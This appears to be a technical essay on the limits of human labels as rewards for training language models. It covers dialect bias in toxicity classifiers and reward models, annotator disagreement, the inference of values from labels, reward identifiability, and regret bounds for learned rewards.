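Some everyday phrases in African American English sound rude to people who don't speak the dialect. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "I saw his ass yesterday", which speakers of the dialect understand as harmless. The toxicity classifier Perspective gave it a score of 95%, compared with 6% for "I saw him yesterday".

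Researchers estimated the dialect of tweets in two large collections labelled by crowd workers. The probability that a tweet was in African American English had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in one collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the other. A classifier that matched the labels perfectly would reproduce both correlations.

Classifiers trained on these collections added more errors. On the first collection, the classifier wrongly flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English, the dialect the estimate associates with white Americans. A developer who compared only overall accuracy would have missed this problem. Accuracy was higher on African American English, at 94% against 88%, because most of those tweets were labeled "offensive" and the classifier got these right.

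Tweets in the two dialects could differ in content, so the correlations do not prove that the labels are wrong. In a more direct test, annotators judged whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone, with "no" counted as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. Tweets in African American English averaged 0.55 when annotators saw only the text and 0.44 when they also saw its likely dialect. Three quarters of the annotators were white, and some may have answered so as not to seem prejudiced, so the lower figure is not necessarily the correct one. But the words were the same in both conditions, so the labels depended partly on what annotators knew about the author.

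Toxicity labels also depend on who the annotators are. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews a study in which annotators with more racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic.

The effect on a generator could be large. Suppose a reference model writes only harmless text, a tenth of it in African American English, and the classifier has the same error rates on this text as on tweets. With a hard-label reward and a KL penalty weight close to zero, the optimal generator is the reference model without the texts that the classifier flags. It keeps 54% of the texts in African American English and 91% of the rest, so the dialect's share falls from 10% to about 6%, even though all the removed texts were harmless.

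### What detoxification did to minority text

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) measured this kind of loss in GPT-2 medium. It tested four methods, all using Jigsaw's labelled comments: further training on non-toxic text, two ways of steering the generator as it writes, and keeping the least toxic of ten outputs. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets with minority identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim".

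The other steering method, GeDi, has an adjustable strength. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on the white-aligned versions of the same tweets. With GeDi at its strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high. Crowd workers preferred GeDi's continuations for staying on topic half as often after prompts in African American English as after white-aligned ones.

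Some of the damage probably came from training on comments and testing on tweets. None of the four methods used reinforcement learning, so the figures don't apply to a generator trained with PPO and a KL penalty. But the cause would be the same, because a reward based on the same labels also penalises the dialect.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found a similar loss in a model of 1.4 billion parameters, which became worse at modelling texts about marginalised groups and texts in their dialects after detoxification. They also found good evidence for the labels, since people rated the detoxified models as less toxic and their ranking of the methods largely agreed with Perspective's. After strong detoxification, however, people often disagreed with the high scores that remained, so the classifier was useful for removing the worst text but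 less useful for deciding what to remove next.

More recent work shows that the bias persists in models newer than the 2019 classifiers. In *How AI Fails* (2025), a small test by a single author, the open classifier toxic-bert gave African American English an average toxicity score of 0.28, compared with 0.15 for standard American English. Differences in content may explain some of that gap, but other studies compare versions of the same text. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), six language models labelled the sentiment of posts in both dialects. Depending on the model, the label changed with the dialect for 13% to 48% of posts, after excluding those on which translation alone had changed it.

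Language models now also do some of the annotators' work. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 of them as annotators, and 18 rated texts in African American English as more toxic. The average gap in toxicity ratings was much smaller than the gaps in ratings of how professional and educated the writer seemed, which were significant for all 19 models. A reward for professional tone could therefore penalise the dialect more than a toxicity reward would.

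Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models trained on preferences. They translated 1,843 test items into African American English, using rules that speakers of the dialect had checked. After translation, all 17 models agreed with the human choices less often, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was significant for 12 of them. One item asked for a partner's phone PIN. A reward model correctly preferred a refusal when the item was in white-aligned English, but preferred the answer "1234" after translation.

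The evidence is mixed on whether reward models penalise the dialect itself. All 17 gave higher average scores to the original texts than to their translations, but raters had found the text some translation rules produced only moderately natural. On 2,365 pairs written by people, 11 of the 17 slightly favoured the African American English version. Reward models normally score responses to prompts, and these pairs had none, so neither test is conclusive.

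Developers can reduce the problem by showing annotators a text's likely dialect or by recruiting annotators who speak it. Faal and colleagues trained their classifier to recognise identity groups separately from toxicity, but that addresses mentions of groups rather than the way their members write.

### Sixty people against forty

Even annotators who understand a text perfectly may disagree about it. Suppose 100 people read two answers to a question about religion, a frank one (text A) and a reverent one (text B). Sixty approve only of A, and forty approve only of B.

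A majority label gives A a 1 and B a 0. Soft labels, which record the proportion of people who approve, give A 0.6 and B 0.4. If people instead choose between the two texts, the Bradley-Terry model gives A a score 0.41 higher than B's. The table shows how often the optimal generator writes A if the reference model writes both equally often.

| Reward | A's reward | B's reward | Share of A, β = 1 | Share of A, β = 0.1 | Share of A, no KL penalty |
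|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | over 0.99 | 1 |
| Soft label, p | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Soft label, log p | −0.51 | −0.92 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Preference score | 0.41 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 1 |

Soft labels keep the disagreement in the classifier, but reward maximisation discards it. Without a KL penalty, every row produces a generator that writes only A, so forty people never see an answer they approve of. With log p and β = 1, the generator matches the split in opinion, but only because the reference model happened to write both texts equally often.

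One argument for writing only A is that a randomly chosen reader approves of it 60% of the time, compared with 52% for a generator that writes A and B in proportion to their support. A developer could instead maximize approval in the less satisfied group, which means writing each text half the time and lowers average approval to 50%. If a third text won approval from 55% of each group, it would be the best choice under this second rule, though A would still have the highest average. The developer has to choose between these rules, because the labels only provide the approval percentages.

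The labels also leave out how much people care. The sixty may like A slightly better while the forty find it deeply insulting, and the labels would be the same.

### Modelling the people who disagree

The usual preference model assumes that all annotators share one set of preferences, as Liu, Shi and Sun explain in their survey. It therefore treats a 60/40 split between A and B as if every annotator slightly preferred A but often chose B anyway. If each person gives only one label, no amount of data can distinguish that case from two groups with firm, opposite views.

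One extension gives each annotator a reliability parameter b, so that the probability of choosing A over B becomes

P(person chooses A) = σ(b[r(A) − r(B)])

This works well when some annotators are careless. In the example it would do harm, because the forty would appear to be unreliable people who keep choosing the worse text.

Other models assign people different reward functions rather than different reliabilities. Liu, Shi and Sun describe reward models that take information about the annotator as an input, so they can predict that one reader will prefer A and another B. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), a survey of conflicting data, describes a network that shares most of its parameters across annotators but predicts each one's label separately. It also cites evidence that models trained on soft labels consistently outperform those trained on a single combined label. This is good evidence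 for keeping disagreement in the data, but it is about predicting labels and doesn't show what a generator should do with them.

A distributional reward model predicts the whole range of scores that people would give a text. It can distinguish a text that everyone finds mediocre from one that half of them love and half hate. But reinforcement learning needs a single number, so the developer must choose between the average, the lowest group score and some other summary.

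Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to build models that serve people with different values, which may mean not giving everyone the same answer. A generator could present both the frank and the reverent view, or ask which the reader wants. If it knew each reader's preference in the example, all 100 people would get a text they approve of. This works less well when the text affects others, as when a reader wants an insulting remark about a neighbour, because the neighbour's values count too.

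Liu, Shi and Sun consider the central statistical challenge to be choosing a target, such as an average, a group's preferences or an individual's. Statistical methods can estimate any of these, but choosing one is a moral and political decision.

### What judgements reveal about values

A label is a piece of an annotator's behaviour, so inferring the annotator's values from it requires an assumption about how values lead to labels. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the link from values to behaviour a planner, which contains all of a person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two.

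The proof is short, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce the observed behaviour anyway. Suppose an annotator approves of offering Amy a lift and rejects the evening at home. Each of these accounts fits both labels perfectly:

| What the annotator values | How the annotator labels |
|---|---|
| Helping Amy | Approves of what they value |
| Leaving Amy stranded | Approves of the opposite of what they value |
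| Neither outcome | Approves of offers out of habit |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest account is not enough to find the true one. The second account reverses both the values and the labelling rule of the first, so it takes hardly any longer to describe. The third may be simpler than the truth, since a realistic description of human biases is long. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that these results depend on measuring simplicity in a reasonable language. More observations of the same kind would not help, because all three accounts predict the same future labels.

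Nobody seriously believes that annotators label everything backwards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people share assumptions about one another that go beyond observed behaviour. If annotators are assumed to be sincere and mostly competent, their labels are good evidence of what they value, but it is hard to know when they are not competent. In the dialect experiment, the ratings fell when annotators knew the likely dialect. A developer has to decide which ratings better reflect the annotators' values, and more labels of either kind would not settle that question.

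### Which ambiguities are harmless

Even if the developer knows exactly how values lead to labels, several reward functions can fit the same data. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which ones, assuming unlimited data. This ambiguity is harmless for a given use if all the functions that fit lead to the same result.

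Suppose the true scores for the Amy prompt are 0.9 for the lift, 0.5 for the taxi and 0.2 for the evening at home, and annotators compare pairs of completions. In "noisy" comparisons, their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. In "error-free" comparisons, they always choose the completion with the higher score. The last column uses the earlier reference probabilities of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, with β = 0.1.

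| Reward function | Scores for lift, taxi, home | Can noisy comparisons rule it out? | Can error-free comparisons? | Share of lifts after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 | – | – | 0.94 |
| Constant added | 10.9, 10.5, 10.2 | No | No | 0.94 |
| Doubled | 1.8, 1.0, 0.4 | Yes | No | over 0.99 |
| Taxi overrated | 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 | Yes | No | 0.71 |

The lift has the highest score in every row, so without a KL penalty all four rewards have the same best policy. With the penalty, adding a constant still doesn't change the best policy, and neither does potential-based shaping, which only moves reward between tokens. The last two changes do alter it. Doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β, so a developer can correct for it by tuning β, but no value of β corrects for a reward that overrates the taxi.

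Noisy comparisons reveal more about the scores than error-free ones because people make more mistakes when two texts are close in value. For example, people would choose the lift over the taxi 60% of the time under the true scores, 69% if the scores were doubled, and 55% if the taxi were overrated. But inferring the scores from these percentages requires knowing the exact pattern of mistakes. If annotators were twice as careful as the model assumes, the true scores would also produce a 69% split.

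A ranking can also give too little information when chance affects the outcome. Suppose one reply in a conversation leads to the taxi for certain, while another leads to the lift or the evening at home with equal probability. Under the true scores, the second reply is better, with an expected score of 0.55 against 0.5. Raising the taxi's score to 0.7 would make the first reply better without changing the ranking of the three outcomes.

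Human comparisons do not limit the reward model's score for a text that nobody could have compared. This is harmless only if the generator never writes such a text. If the reference model wrote a fourth completion of this kind one time in a thousand, and the reward model happened to give it a score of 1.5, the share of lifts after training would fall to 0.20.

Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result for moving a learned reward to a new environment. If actions have different consequences in the new environment, then for many kinds of data, the learned reward can fit the training data perfectly and still assign any values to the affected actions. The result applies to rewards that depend on what happens after an action, such as a reward for helping Amy that depends on whether she catches her flight.

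### What a low error guarantees

Real classifiers don't match their labels exactly, and developers usually report an average error on test data. The measure that matters after training is regret, which is how much less true reward the generator earns than the best possible generator would. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves that a small enough error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed error above zero, there are realistic data distributions that allow high regret.

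Both halves follow from how an average works. Let D(y) be the frequency of text y in the test data and ε the average absolute error. The error on any one text is then at most ε/D(y). If every possible text has a frequency of at least δ, no error exceeds ε/δ, and

regret ≤ 2ε/δ

The bound includes a factor of 2 because the reward model may underrate the best generator's texts and overrate those of the generator it trains. With three equally common texts and an average error of 0.01, regret is at most 0.06. But even short sentences have about 10<sup>40</sup> possible forms, so δ is close to zero and the bound is too large to be useful.

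High regret is possible when a bad generator would write texts that are rare in the data, because overrating those texts barely changes the average error. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems remain even when training penalizes the generator for moving away from a reference model.

A more useful guarantee assumes a limit on how far the generator's texts differ from the test data. If neither the best generator nor the trained one produces any text more than C times as often as it occurs in the data, regret is at most 2Cε. With ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.1 for C = 5. For C = 100 it is 2, which guarantees nothing if scores lie between 0 and 1, because regret then can't exceed 1 anyway.

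The KL penalty can sometimes provide such a limit. With log p as the reward and β = 1, the optimal generator makes no text in the earlier Amy example more than 2.8 times as probable as the reference model does. So if the classifier's average error is 0.05 on the reference model's completions, it is at most 0.14 on the optimal generator's.

*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that part of the loss is unavoidable when a system learns only from a fixed dataset. For every learning method, some true reward leads to regret of the order of

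√(Cε) + R<sub>max</sub> √(C log|F| / N)

Here ε is the average squared error of the best available reward function, R<sub>max</sub> is the largest possible reward, |F| is the number of candidate reward functions and N is the number of observations. More labels shrink the second term but not the first. This is a worst case, and an ordinary task may be much easier.

All these guarantees are relative to the true reward and assume that the test data measure it correctly. If annotators share a mistake, a classifier can match all their labels and still lead to high regret relative to what people value.

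### What a label leaves out

An offer to drive Amy to the airport sounds kind unless the speaker has been drinking. The classifier's only input is the prompt and the completion, so it gives the offer the same score whether the speaker is drunk or sober, unless the text mentions the drinking. Peng and colleagues give the example of quoting toxic speech to condemn it, and point out that heroes in stories often use violence for good ends. Sap and colleagues mention words that a group has reclaimed but that remain offensive when outsiders use them.

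Longer texts solve some of these problems. Welbl and colleagues found that the usual 20-token continuations could give raters too little context, and that cutting off a text mid-word could leave a fragment that looked like an insult. Human ratings and Perspective's scores tended to agree more on longer texts. But even with longer texts, raters don't see what readers will do with them, or what happens when someone follows advice that a rater approved.

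A label also leaves out the reason for the judgement. One person may object to the speaker staying home because Amy needs help, and another because the speaker had promised to drive her. Both would label this text the same way, but they would disagree if the speaker had made no promise. The Goofus and Gallant annotators often gave different principles for the same judgement.

Training on one value can also change behaviour on others. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained four language models on one value at a time and measured the effect on 66 values. The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other (a correlation of 0.05). The similarity between the models' internal activations when they applied the two values was a better predictor (0.45).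 The models were trained directly on preferences and on examples, not with a classifier reward, but the results are a reason to test more than the value that the labels describe.

Norms also change after annotators finish their work. Bang and colleagues chose sexism for their classifier partly because its definition has changed over time and still differs between cultures. An ordinary classifier keeps the definition it learned from its labels, while theirs can follow an updated written value. The drawback is that it is meant to apply any value it receives, including the view that certain roles are more appropriate for women. Someone still has to choose the value, but the choice is now written down, where others can criticize it.

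### Where labels are good evidence

Labels are still useful, because people usually have reasons for their judgements, and those reasons often reflect what they value. In Sap and colleagues' experiment, pairs of annotators agreed 76% of the time on whether a tweet could offend anyone, although the question was subjective. Welbl and colleagues' raters confirmed that a generator with lower toxicity scores wrote less toxic text on average. A developer without labels would have to rely on their own judgement, which represents fewer people.

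Labels work best for narrow norms that nearly everyone shares. If 97 of 100 people reject a text, majority labels, soft labels and most ways of weighting annotator groups lead to the same decision. Annotators are also unlikely to misread a plain threat of violence in the same way, and context will rarely make one acceptable. "Never threaten the user" is therefore a safer basis for a reward than "be a good friend". The label still shows only whether a text breaks the norm, so it is better evidence for ruling texts out than for ranking the rest.

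The toxic-bert scores in *How AI Fails* partly support this. The average threat score was 1.3 times as high for African American English as for standard American English, the smallest ratio of the six categories. The ratio was 1.9 for toxicity and 2.7 for insults. But the largest ratio, almost 9, was for identity hate, which is also a narrow category that nearly everyone condemns. The classifier probably scores reclaimed words as slurs. Labels for a narrow, widely shared norm can still be unreliable if whether a statement violates the norm depends on who is speaking.
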